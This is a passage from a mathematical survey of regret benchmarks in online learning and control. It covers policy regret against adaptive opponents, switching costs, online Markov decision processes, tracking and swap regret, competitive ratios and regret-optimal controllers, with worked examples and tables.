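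Any learner with low regret does badly here. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating earns at least 1 less than defecting would have in that round, so regret is at least the number of times the learner cooperated. A learner with a regret of at most 10 therefore cooperates at most ten times. Each cooperation leads to at most one by the opponent, so the learner's total can't exceed 134. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner that does well when we let the opponent respond must also have low ordinary regret. Against tit-for-tat, such a learner can't have low ordinary regret, because earning close to 3 per round requires cooperating in at least about two thirds of the rounds.

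Having both players learn does not help either. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two players with vanishing regret end up defecting almost all the time and earn about 1 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round, but each player's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the ordinary benchmark as the loss in a peculiar situation where the adversary reacts to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly plays something else. They warn that an algorithm can keep its regret low by provoking the adversary into making every action bad, and is then "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Always defecting against tit-for-tat has this effect.

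Their alternative lets the loss in each round depend on the whole history of actions, and charges a fixed action for the history it would have produced. Writing $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ for the loss in round $t$ after the actions $i_1,\dots,i_t$, the *policy regret* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\right]-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(i,\dots,i).$$

For an oblivious adversary, only the last action in the brackets affects the loss, so policy regret is the same as ordinary expected regret. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of 196 in payoffs, or about 39 if we turn each payoff into a loss between 0 and 1 by subtracting it from 5 and dividing the result by 5.

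No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than $T$. Let $y$ be the learner's most likely first action, which it plays with some probability $p\ge1/N$. The adversary sets every loss to 0 in the first round. In every later round, it sets every loss to 1 if the learner began with $y$ and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while playing any other action in every round would have incurred no loss. With two actions and 100 rounds, policy regret is at least 49.5. Full information would not help, because the first action determines all later losses and the learner chooses it before seeing any. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss in every round.

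That adversary punishes the learner forever for a single move, but a milder one can also defeat a specific algorithm. Suppose a toll authority sets the toll on each of ten roads equal to the probability that Exp3 would take it. Arora and colleagues show that Exp3's probabilities then become uniform, so it pays about 0.1 per trip indefinitely. If a driver stuck to one road, its toll would fall towards zero, because the authority would calculate that Exp3 would move elsewhere.

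### Opponents with a short memory

The first-move adversary needs to remember round 1 for the whole game. Arora and colleagues call an adversary *$m$-memory-bounded* if each loss depends only on the learner's current action and its previous $m$ actions. Tit-for-tat has $m=1$.

Against such an adversary, the learner can find out what a fixed action would really have cost by repeating it. Arora and colleagues divide the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds, play one action throughout each batch, and give Exp3 the batch's average loss as if it were a single round. In the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous action. After that, each loss is exactly what it would have been if the learner had always played the current action. If the original algorithm has regret at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the batched one has policy regret of at most

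$$\tau R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the ordinary regret over $T/\tau$ batches, multiplied by $\tau$. The second accounts for the contaminated rounds at the start of each batch, and the third for an incomplete batch at the end. Since Exp3's regret over $J$ batches grows like $\sqrt J$, the first term grows like $\sqrt{T\tau}$. The best batch length is therefore of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

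Against tit-for-tat, this guarantee is useless for short games. Over 100 rounds, the best batch length is 5 and the bound is 62, which is worse than the policy regret of 39 from always defecting. Over a million rounds, with batches of 113, the bound is about 27,000, while always defecting has a policy regret of about 400,000.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the idea to adversaries that respond to the learner's last $m$ policies. The benchmark evaluates each fixed policy against the adversary's "stationary response", the behaviour the adversary settles into once the learner has kept that policy for $m$ episodes.

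Sometimes the learner has no choice about batches, as when a clinical trial releases results only at irregular reviews. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, show that ordinary regret then depends on the batch lengths $b_1,b_2,\dots$ through the root of their summed squares. Hedge's bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}\sum_j b_j^2}.$$

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 107 if the learner can update after every round and 1,073 if it can update only every 100 rounds. A single batch covering half the rounds would raise the bound to about 5,400, even if the learner updated after every round in the other half.

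### What it costs to switch

A learner may incur an extra loss whenever it changes its action, as a factory does when it reconfigures a production line. If each change adds a loss of 1, this is another case of an adversary with a memory of one action. Playing the best fixed action throughout adds no such loss.

With full information, switching costs hardly matter, because the lazy version of Kalai and Vempala's perturbed leader changes its action rarely enough to keep total regret at order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With bandit feedback, batching gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that this is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. They describe this as the first clear gap between bandit feedback and full information in how regret grows with $T$. For a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

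Their adversary gives all the actions the same randomly varying loss, except that one secret action's loss is always lower by $\epsilon$. A learner who stays with one action sees its loss go up and down but can't tell whether that action is the best one. The learner has to switch actions to compare them, and because the random variation partly masks the difference, it needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches to find the best action. If it makes fewer, it loses about $\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon=T^{-1/3}$, both options add about $T^{2/3}$ to its regret.

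Dekel and colleagues build each round's shared variation by adding noise to the value from an earlier round, found by changing the last 1 in the round number's binary form to 0. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176. Over 10,000 rounds, no value contains more than 14 noise terms, so the values drift much less than an ordinary random walk, which would soon leave the range from 0 to 1. If the variation were fresh noise in each round, the learner could average it away by playing each action in one long stretch, but the dependence between distant rounds prevents this.

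Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the remaining logarithms. Provided that $T$ is large compared with $N$, the optimal regret is of order

$$\frac{N^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\left(\ln(2+T/N)\right)^{2/3}}.$$

Playing one action throughout each batch is therefore not quite optimal. Gan's learner gets more information from each switch by switching at a random moment inside each batch and comparing average losses just before and just after, over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. For two actions and a million rounds, the denominator is about 5.6, though the result determines the regret only up to a constant factor.

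### Opponents who remember through their own moves

Even when each player looks back only a limited number of rounds, one action by the learner can affect the opponent's play forever. For example, an opponent might cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It looks back just one round, but after the learner defects once, it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. In Arora and colleagues' terms, this opponent has unlimited memory, since its behaviour depends on the learner's whole history.

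Liu and colleagues therefore use a different condition for repeated games. They define *repeated policy regret*, which compares the learner with strategies that may respond to the history and change over time, while the opponents respond to each strategy's moves. They prove that this regret can be forced to grow linearly unless the comparison strategies change slowly and neither those strategies nor the opponents can distinguish all histories perfectly. They make the second requirement precise by assuming that memory fades exponentially. If two histories agree on their last $L$ rounds, the probability of any move after one must be at least $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ times its probability after the other, for some $\gamma<1$. With $\gamma=1/2$ and the last ten rounds in common, earlier rounds can change a probability by at most about 0.05 per cent.

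Exact tit-for-tat violates this condition, because one move by the learner changes the opponent's probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. A noisy version satisfies it, but its $\gamma$ may be too large. One of Liu and colleagues' algorithms minimises a simplified regret in which the learner deviates in only one round at a time. In a two-player game, the algorithm's guarantee requires $\gamma\le1/8$. An opponent that copies the learner's last move with a fixed probability meets this requirement only if that probability is at most 8/15, so it barely responds to the learner.

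Another of their algorithms allows much stronger reactions, such as copying nine times out of ten. It requires bounded memory, a minimum amount of random play, and strategies that change slowly. For a given total amount of change, the number of rounds needed to bring regret per round below $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many rounds. In experiments, minimising these forms of regret led to more cooperative play in games such as the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each can play safe alone.

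### Policies in a system with a state

Often the learner changes its future losses by moving a system from one state to another. In a *Markov decision process*, the learner sees the current state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. In the online version, the transition probabilities are fixed and known but the losses vary arbitrarily. The comparison class consists of *stationary policies*, each of which assigns an action to every state. The benchmark for Hannan consistency is the best stationary policy in hindsight, with each policy's losses computed on the states it would have visited itself.

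This is impossible in some systems. If the first action sends the system into one of two states from which it never returns, the first-move adversary can put all the losses in whichever state the learner is more likely to enter. The usual remedy is to assume *uniform mixing*, which means that under every policy, each round multiplies the distance between any two distributions over states by at most $e^{-1/\tau}$. With $\tau=5$, the starting point has almost no influence after 23 rounds.

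*Relax but stay in control* (2013) uses this assumption to split the regret in two. The first part treats each policy as if it had been running forever, so every policy has a well-defined long-run loss in each round and the problem becomes an ordinary online learning problem. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies, but Hedge's bound on this part over 10,000 rounds is only 331. The second part is the error from treating each policy as if it had always been running. Each time the learner changes its policy, the system takes a while to settle down, which acts like a switching cost. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) turns the problem into Hedge's problem with switching costs. It also describes each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, which takes 60 numbers in this example instead of a list of billions of policies.

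Under full information, Even-Dar and colleagues obtained regret of order $\sqrt T$ in this setting, and *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) recovers the same rate with a minimax argument. With bandit feedback, the worst-case regret rises to $T^{2/3}$, because the setting includes problems with switching costs, where the state is the last action. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) also lets an adversary choose the transition probabilities. Regret is still of order $\sqrt T$ under uniform mixing, but the paper's algorithm is efficient only for a small comparison class.

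Uniform mixing is a strong assumption. It fails, for example, when the state is the learner's last move against tit-for-tat, because the policy "repeat your last move" keeps the learner in its starting state forever. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, object that the assumption restricts exponentially many policies at once and is hard to check. In their version, the learner chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and incurs a penalty for departing from a default random motion. They then need to assume only that the effect of the starting state fades under the default motion, which a computer can check quickly.

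### Control with arbitrary disturbances

Control theory deals with systems whose state is a list of numbers. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* treats a system of the form

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control and $w_t$ a disturbance about which nobody assumes any probability distribution. After choosing $u_t$, the controller pays $c_t(x_t,u_t)$. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) defines its regret as

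$$C_T-\min_{\pi}C_T(\pi).$$

Here $C_T$ is the controller's total cost over $T$ rounds, and $C_T(\pi)$ is the total cost of the states and controls that policy $\pi$ would itself have produced. This is policy regret, with the same disturbances for every policy.

Suppose a room's temperature differs from its target by $x_t$ degrees, with $x_{t+1}=0.8x_t+u_t+w_t$ and a loss of $x_t^2$ in each round. The room starts at its target, and sunshine adds one degree per round ($w_t=1$). A controller that does nothing ($u_t=0$) lets the room drift to five degrees above target, for a total loss of 2,319 over 100 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because each round's loss depends only on the current temperature, which that round's control cannot change. A constant control of −1 would have kept the room at its target with zero loss, so the policy regret is 2,319. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online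 Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) uses the best constant control as one of its benchmarks.

Two features make the counterfactual tractable here. The first is that the controller can recover each disturbance afterwards, since $w_t=x_{t+1}-0.8x_t-u_t$. It can then simulate what any policy would have done, which a player facing an unknown opponent cannot do. The second is that old decisions fade. The effect of a control shrinks by a fifth each round and is down to about 1 per cent after 20 rounds. If the controller switches to −1 once the room is five degrees too warm, the excess costs about 69 in total, however long the room has been warm. (Systems that would drift away by themselves need a stabilising rule first.)

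A rule of the form $u_t=-kx_t$ is awkward to learn directly because a change in $k$ affects later states through powers of $0.8-k$, and the cost may have several separate low points. *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021) uses *disturbance-action controllers*, which set the control to a weighted sum of recent disturbances, usually on top of a fixed stabilising rule. States and controls are then linear in the weights, so a convex cost remains convex in them. The learner can adjust the weights after each round, and if it does so slowly enough, the current state is close to what it would have been if the current weights had always been in use. The comparator's weights can be the best for the whole sequence of disturbances and costs.

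*Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* (2021) lists regret bounds of order $T^{2/3}$, $\sqrt T$ and $\ln T$ for this setting, and contrasts them with competing against a clairvoyant controller, which is not limited to a fixed policy. The $T^{2/3}$ bound allows for a system whose dynamics the controller must also learn, while the $\ln T$ bound requires sufficiently curved costs. All three assume that the disturbances would have been the same under another policy. If the controller's first action could permanently change the disturbances, it would not help that the action's direct effect on the system fades.

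## Stronger benchmarks and what they cost

On a sequence of 50 ones followed by 50 zeros, each constant guess makes 50 mistakes, while a comparator that may switch once makes none. Hedge, tuned for 100 rounds, makes 50.5 mistakes in expectation, about 47 of them in the second half. Its regret is only 0.5 because the best constant guess does no better than a coin flip. Stronger benchmarks avoid this problem by changing the information the comparator has or what it may do, but the learner's guarantee is then weaker.

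### A comparator that may switch

*Tracking regret* compares the learner with the best sequence of actions, chosen in hindsight, that changes at most $k$ times. We could run Hedge with each such sequence as a policy, but for 10,000 bits and ten switches there are more than $10^{33}$ sequences.

The learner only has to store $N$ weights, one for each action. Each sequence of actions has a starting weight equal to its probability under a random process that begins with a random action and in each round switches to a different one with a small probability $\alpha$. An action's weight is the combined weight of the sequences that play it next. After each round, the learner multiplies every action's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$, as in Hedge. It then takes a fraction $\alpha$ of each action's weight and splits it equally among the other actions. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published this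 rule, known as *fixed share*, in 1998.

In Hedge's proof, the comparator's starting weight replaces $1/N$. With $\alpha=k/(T-1)$ and a tuned learning rate, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\left[\ln N+k\left(1+\ln\frac{(N-1)T}{k}\right)\right]}.$$

For a lower bound, divide the game into $k+1$ blocks of fair coin flips and let the comparator use the better constant guess in each block. For 10,000 bits, the two bounds are:

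| Switches allowed | Fixed share's regret is at most | Coin flips force at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 40 |
| 1 | 233 | 56 |
| 10 | 632 | 132 |
| 100 | 1,675 | 401 |

On the sequence of 50 ones and 50 zeros, fixed share tuned for one switch expects about 8.5 mistakes.

### A comparator that may drift

If the actions are numbers, a comparator may change its action slightly in every round, so its total movement is more informative than its number of switches. *Dynamic regret* is regret against a sequence of actions $u_1,\dots,u_T$ that may change from round to round. The sequence's total movement is called its *path length*, $P=\sum_t|u_{t+1}-u_t|$.

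A learner can compete with such sequences by *online gradient descent*, one of the standard methods in Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*. After each round, the learner moves its number a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In bit prediction, let $x_t$ be the probability of guessing 1, and let $g_t$ be the slope of the loss at $x_t$, which is 1 or −1. The new value is $x_t-\eta g_t$, cut off at 0 and 1, so

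$$(x_{t+1}-u_t)^2\;\le\;(x_t-u_t)^2-2\eta\,g_t(x_t-u_t)+\eta^2.$$

The product $g_t(x_t-u_t)$ is the learner's extra loss in the round. Whenever the learner does worse than the comparator, it therefore moves closer to it, apart from an overshoot of at most $\eta^2$. The comparator's own move can then increase the squared distance by at most $2|u_{t+1}-u_t|$. Adding up the rounds gives a regret of at most

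$$\frac{1+2P}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{(1+2P)\,T}$$

for the best step size. With $P=1$ and 100 rounds the bound is 17, though on our sequence this learner expects only about 4.4 mistakes. It takes six rounds to move from 1 to 0 after the change.

The best step size depends on $P$, which the learner doesn't know. For 10,000 rounds, it can run eight copies of the algorithm with step sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and use Hedge to choose among them. This adds at most 102 to the regret and raises the rest of the bound by about 6 per cent. If the comparator's movement is unlimited, regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds whatever method the learner uses.

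### Regret on every interval

Another approach keeps the comparator fixed but measures regret over intervals of the sequence. Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri call this measure adaptive regret, and Andrew and colleagues describe it as the largest regret over any interval. On our sequence, Hedge's regret is 0.5 overall but about 47 on the second half.

Hedge adapts slowly because an action's weight can become extremely small, and the action must recover all its lost ground before the learner plays it again. Fixed share prevents this. With $\alpha=1/T$, every action starts every interval with a probability of at least $1/((N-1)T)$. Starting Hedge's proof at the beginning of the interval then gives a regret over $m$ rounds of at most

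$$\sqrt{\frac m2\big[1+\ln((N-1)T)\big]},$$

if the learning rate suits intervals of that length. For any 1,000 consecutive bits out of 10,000, this is 71. A fresh copy of Hedge that knew when the interval began would have a bound of 19.

Small regret on every interval also implies small tracking regret, since a comparator that switches $k$ times uses one fixed action on each of $k+1$ intervals.

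### Replacing the learner's own actions

*Swap regret* compares the learner with an edited version of its own play. The comparator applies one fixed replacement rule throughout, such as Blum and Mansour's "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". It may choose a different replacement for each action, so swap regret is

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\max_j\sum_{t=1}^T p_t(i)\big[\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(j)\big].$$

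(*Internal regret* allows only one action to change.) Replacing every action with the same one gives ordinary regret, so swap regret is never smaller.

With only two actions, swap regret differs little from ordinary regret. Replacing every guess of 0 with a 1 is the same as always guessing 1, so swap regret is at most twice the ordinary regret when the ordinary regret is positive. Hedge's swap regret on the 50 ones and 50 zeros is only 1. Swap regret therefore doesn't help detect that the environment has changed.

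Even with only three actions, a learner can have zero regret but large swap regret. Suppose the losses of A, B and C are $(1,1,0)$ in odd rounds and $(1,0,1)$ in even rounds, and the learner plays A in odd rounds and B in even ones. Over 100 rounds it loses 50. The best fixed actions, B and C, also lose 50, so its regret is zero. If it had played C whenever it played A, it would have lost nothing, so its swap regret is 50.

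Low swap regret matters in game theory because it leads players towards a correlated equilibrium. Blum and Mansour achieve it with $N$ copies of an ordinary learner, one for each action. Copy $i$ recommends a distribution $q_t^i$ to use in place of action $i$. The learner chooses probabilities that satisfy

$$p_t(j)=\sum_i p_t(i)\,q_t^i(j),$$

so following the recommendations leaves its distribution unchanged. It then charges copy $i$ the losses $p_t(i)\ell_t$. The copies' losses add up to the learner's own loss, and each copy does nearly as well as the best replacement for its action. If every copy runs Hedge with the same learning rate, the regret terms add up to $N\ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$, because the probabilities $p_t(i)$ sum to 1 in each round. For the best rate, swap regret is at most

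$$\sqrt{\frac{TN\ln N}{2}}.$$

For ten actions and 1,000 rounds this is 107, compared with 34 for ordinary regret. For 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds it is 5,877, compared with 186.

### Faster rates for swap regret

In 2023, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*) and, independently, Peng and Rubinstein (*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*) found how to avoid the factor $N$ when the target is a fixed average regret. Both methods run ordinary learners at several speeds and play the average of their distributions.

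Suppose an ordinary learner needs $M$ rounds to bring its average regret down to $\varepsilon$. We can arrange $d$ learners in levels so that each keeps its distribution fixed while the next one updates $M$ times. The next learner restarts at the start of each such period. A replacement rule turns the slower learner's fixed distribution into another fixed distribution, and the faster learner does nearly as well as this new distribution. Each level's loss after replacement is therefore at least the next level's actual loss minus $\varepsilon$ per round. When we average over the levels, almost everything cancels except the first level's loss, which has weight $1/d$. After $M^d$ rounds, average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon+1/d$.

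The gain depends on how small the regret has to be. For a million actions, the two methods need about this many rounds:

| Average swap regret | One copy per action | Learners at several speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 million | 15 million |
| 0.2 | 173 million | $6\times10^{22}$ |

The new method is far better when there are too many actions to list. With $2^{100}$ actions and a target of 0.5, it needs about 2 billion rounds instead of $10^{32}$. Dagan and colleagues point out that it also works for infinite classes of finite Littlestone dimension. However, the method assumes that we score the learner by the expected loss of its distribution. If we instead score the actions it draws, an adaptive adversary can still force it to take on the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

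Peng and Rubinstein prove that the poor dependence on $\varepsilon$ is largely unavoidable. An adversary can force swap regret of at least the order of the smaller of $T/\ln T$ and roughly $\sqrt{NT}$. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) gives a similar bound for actions made of $d$ yes-or-no choices. Even with full information, swap regret can be of order $T/(\ln T)^6$ unless $T$ is extremely large compared with $d$. A comparator restricted to linear replacement rules on $d$-dimensional actions is easier to match, and the optimal order of regret is then $d\sqrt T$. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves the lower bound for this case.

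A learner that picks a number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many actions to replace, but it could use only $m$ evenly spaced numbers. Rounding then adds regret of order $T/m$, and luck adds about $\sqrt{T/m}$ for each number, or $\sqrt{Tm}$ in total. The best choice of $m$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, reduce this to order $\sqrt T\ln T$ for convex losses of bounded slope. They use the minimax exchange, which lets the learner know the distribution of the next loss before choosing. The learner uses a fine grid when that distribution is narrow, because luck then matters little, and a coarse grid when it is wide. They also turn this existence proof into an efficient algorithm. One application is forecasting medians, such as the amount of rainfall that the weather is equally likely to exceed or fall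 short of. A forecaster with low swap regret could not have gained much by replacing every forecast of 5 millimetres with some other amount.

### Dividing by the best possible cost

The *competitive ratio* divides the learner's total cost by the cost of the best sequence of actions. An algorithm has ratio $c$ if, on every input sequence, its total cost is at most $c$ times the cost of the best sequence of actions, plus a constant. No algorithm can achieve such a ratio in bit prediction, because the best sequence of actions makes no mistakes.

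Ratios are more useful when the learner sees each cost before acting but also incurs a cost for changing its action. For example, a data centre may know the current demand but not whether it will last long enough to justify starting more servers. Andrew and colleagues give an algorithm with a ratio of 2 for choosing a single number under convex costs. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee both a constant ratio and sublinear regret, even when the costs are linear and the learner sees each one before acting.

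To see why, let the learner choose $x$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0. Moving between 0 and 1 adds 1 to its total loss, and each round adds either $(1-x)/2$ or $x/2$. The adversary uses $(1-x)/2$ for up to 80 rounds, then $x/2$ for 160 rounds. If the learner stays below 0.2 during the first 80 rounds, its total loss is at least 32, while moving to 1 and back would have given a total of only 2.

To avoid this ratio of 16, the learner has to move further. But moving costs twice as much as it saves in the first round, so at some point the learner's total must exceed the cost of staying at 0 by a fixed amount. As soon as it does, the adversary switches to $x/2$. Staying at 0 now costs nothing, so the learner can't make up the difference. If this happens in a fixed fraction of the 240-round segments, regret grows linearly. Longer segments rule out any other constant ratio in the same way.

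When the learner's action is a single number, it can trade a higher competitive ratio for lower regret. Andrew and colleagues have the learner multiply the cost of moving by $\theta$ when choosing its action, and add one random bias at the start. The competitive ratio is then $1+\theta$ and the regret is of order $T/\theta+\theta$. With $\theta=100$, the ratio is 101 and, for large $T$, regret per round is a hundredth of what it would be with $\theta=1$, up to a constant factor.

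Whether low regret conflicts with a good competitive ratio depends on the comparison class. In Andrew and colleagues' problem, the class contains only constant actions, none of which has a good ratio. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022) studies linear control, where the class of disturbance-action controllers contains a close approximation to the controller with the best ratio. A learner with low regret against this class therefore nearly achieves that ratio, with an additional loss of order $\sqrt T$ at most, ignoring logarithms.

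### A controller that knows every disturbance

In *regret-optimal control*, the comparator is the *non-causal controller*. It is given all the disturbances in advance and can apply any sequence of controls, so no other controller has a lower cost. The benchmark is still computable because the system is linear and the costs are quadratic.

Put all the controls in one list $u$ and all the disturbances in another list $w$. In a linear system, with suitable scaling, the total cost is

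$$J(u,w)=\|Fu+Gw\|^2+\|u\|^2,$$

where the matrices $F$ and $G$ describe how controls and disturbances affect the states. For any fixed $w$, this is a quadratic bowl in $u$. Its lowest point is

$$u^\circ=-(I+F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top G\,w,$$

so the non-causal controls are a linear function of the disturbances. Completing the square, as in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025), gives

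$$J(u,w)-J(u^\circ,w)=(u-u^\circ)^\top(I+F^\top F)(u-u^\circ).$$

Regret is therefore a squared distance between two sets of controls. Minimising it in the worst case means approximating a linear rule that uses future disturbances with one that doesn't. *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021) reduces this to the *Nehari problem*, a classical matrix approximation problem that has an explicit solution in this case. It also shows that nonlinear controllers cannot do better. With general dynamics or costs, the non-causal controls may not be linear in the disturbances, and regret may not be a squared distance.

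Here is a small example with two disturbances, $a$ and $b$. The controller sets $u_1$ before seeing either, and $u_2$ after seeing $a$ but not $b$. Its cost is

$$(u_1-a-b)^2+(u_2-b)^2+a^2.$$

The non-causal controller pays only the unavoidable $a^2$. With no information, the causal controller sets $u_1=0$, and its only remaining choice is the number $x$ in $u_2=xa$. Its regret is $(a+b)^2+(b-xa)^2$. Three standard aims lead to three different choices:

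| Aim | $x$ | Average regret, independent disturbances of variance 1 | Worst regret ÷ $(a^2+b^2)$ | Worst cost ÷ $(a^2+b^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost ($H_2$ control) | 0 | 3 | 2.62 | 3 |
| Lowest worst-case cost ($H_\infty$ control) | 0.62 | 3.38 | 2.18 | 2.62 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With $x=1$, regret equals $2(a^2+b^2)$ for every pair of disturbances. The controller responds to $a$, even though $a$ doesn't help predict $b$, because doing so makes $u_2$ most accurate when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, which is when $u_1$ has the largest error. The $H_\infty$ controller responds less strongly because its objective also includes the unavoidable $a^2$. Subtracting the unavoidable loss also changed the decision of Savage's farmer.

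For larger systems, *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* turns the regret problem into an $H_\infty$ problem. Requiring regret to be at most $\gamma^2\|w\|^2$ is the same as requiring

$$J(u,w)\;\le\;\gamma^2\|w\|^2+J(u^\circ,w).$$

The right side is quadratic in $w$, so it equals $\|\Delta w\|^2$ for some causal, invertible matrix $\Delta$. If we treat $\Delta w$ as the disturbance, the inequality becomes an ordinary bound on worst-case cost. The resulting controller has twice as many state variables as the original system, and a simple search finds the smallest possible $\gamma$.

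### A guarantee that grows with the disturbances

The regret bound is $\gamma^2\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|^2$, the *energy* of the disturbances, is the sum of their squares. If the disturbances die out, total regret stays bounded. If their typical size stays at 1, the bound grows like $\gamma^2T$. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) notes that linear growth can be unavoidable even when the disturbances are random, because the non-causal controller is given each random draw in advance.

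In the room from the previous section, with $x_{t+1}=0.8x_t+u_t+w_t$ and a loss of $x_t^2$, this guarantee is very different from low policy regret. The non-causal controller cancels every disturbance and has zero loss. The best regret a causal controller can guarantee is the energy of the disturbances, and the rule $u_t=-0.8x_t$ achieves it. Under constant sunshine of one degree per round, this rule keeps the room one degree too warm, for a regret of 99 over 100 rounds. A learner with low policy regret would find that a constant control of −1 removes the loss. The regret-optimal controller can't try this, because the first time it cooled the room in anticipation of sunshine, a cold draught could push its regret above the energy.

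In simulations of an inverted pendulum, *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* found that the regret-optimal controller did almost as well as the $H_2$ controller under random Gaussian disturbances. Under a sawtooth disturbance, its cost was lower than the $H_2$ controller's and about a tenth of the $H_\infty$ controller's. Under sine waves, it was about a hundredth of the $H_\infty$ controller's. These tests favour methods that adapt to regular disturbances. Kargin, Hajar and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon*, warn that regret-optimal controllers can be too cautious under random ones. Their alternative minimises the largest expected regret over all disturbance distributions within a chosen distance of a nominal one. A distance of zero gives the $H_2$ controller, and as the distance grows, the method approaches the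 regret-optimal controller.

Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, bound the regret of the $H_\infty$ controller. The bound grows with what they call the "disturbance-reality gap", the distance between the worst-case disturbance the controller is designed for and the disturbance that occurs.

The benchmark is less clear when the controller has only noisy measurements. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control*, prove that no single non-causal controller is best for every combination of disturbances and noise, so the designer has to choose a benchmark. They use the non-causal controller with the lowest average cost. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) extends the reduction to any reference controller. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) strengthens the comparator further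 by giving it the exact dynamics of a system for which the causal controller has only an approximate model. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (2022) gives an explicit solution for minimising the ratio of the two costs instead of their difference.

### Limited lookahead

A useful benchmark may not require knowledge of the entire future. *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers* (2026) gives the causal controller advance knowledge of only the next $p$ disturbances. In its example, regret against the non-causal controller falls rapidly as $p$ increases.

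In *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, Polatov and Sabag (2026) limit the comparator's lookahead. Their systems have finitely many states, actions and disturbances but otherwise arbitrary dynamics, so there is no quadratic structure to exploit. The comparator follows a fixed rule that uses its current state, the current disturbance and the next $k-1$ disturbances. The causal controller sees each disturbance only after acting.

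The method simulates the comparator with a delay of $k$ rounds, by which time the causal controller has observed every disturbance the comparator used. The controller needs to store only its current state, the comparator's state $k$ rounds ago and the last $k$ disturbances. Dynamic programming over combinations of these values finds the controller with the smallest worst-case regret. When future rewards are discounted by a fixed factor, repeated updates converge to a unique solution, and a separate calculation handles the first $k$ rounds.

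The number of combinations is $|S|^2|W|^k$ for $|S|$ states and $|W|$ disturbances. In Polatov and Sabag's inventory problem, with 40 stock levels and 24 demand levels, there are 38,400 combinations for $k=1$ and about 22 million for $k=3$. An ordinary controller for random demand needs only the 40 stock levels.

They tested the controllers with demand that switched between a low average rate and one three units higher. Their discounted costs were:

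| Controller | Low rate 4 | Low rate 8 | Low rate 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for the worst case | 57.5 | 51.4 | 72.2 |
| Designed for random demand with rate 2 | 29.8 | 65.2 | 133.7 |
| Designed for random demand with rate 5 | 19.0 | 45.2 | 113.0 |
| Regret-optimal, $k=1$ | 44.3 | 41.9 | 78.9 |
| Regret-optimal, $k=2$ | 39.9 | 38.5 | 82.0 |

The regret-optimal controllers were best only at the middle rate, but never the worst. At the low rate, their cost was more than twice that of the controller designed for a rate of 5, so someone with a good model of demand is better off using it. Giving the comparator more lookahead did not always help, as $k=1$ did better than $k=2$ at the highest rate.

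### The comparators side by side

Rates in this table are for full information. The rates marked "order" leave out constant factors.

| Measure | What the comparator knows | What it may do | Attainable guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannan's regret | All losses | Play one action throughout | $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ |
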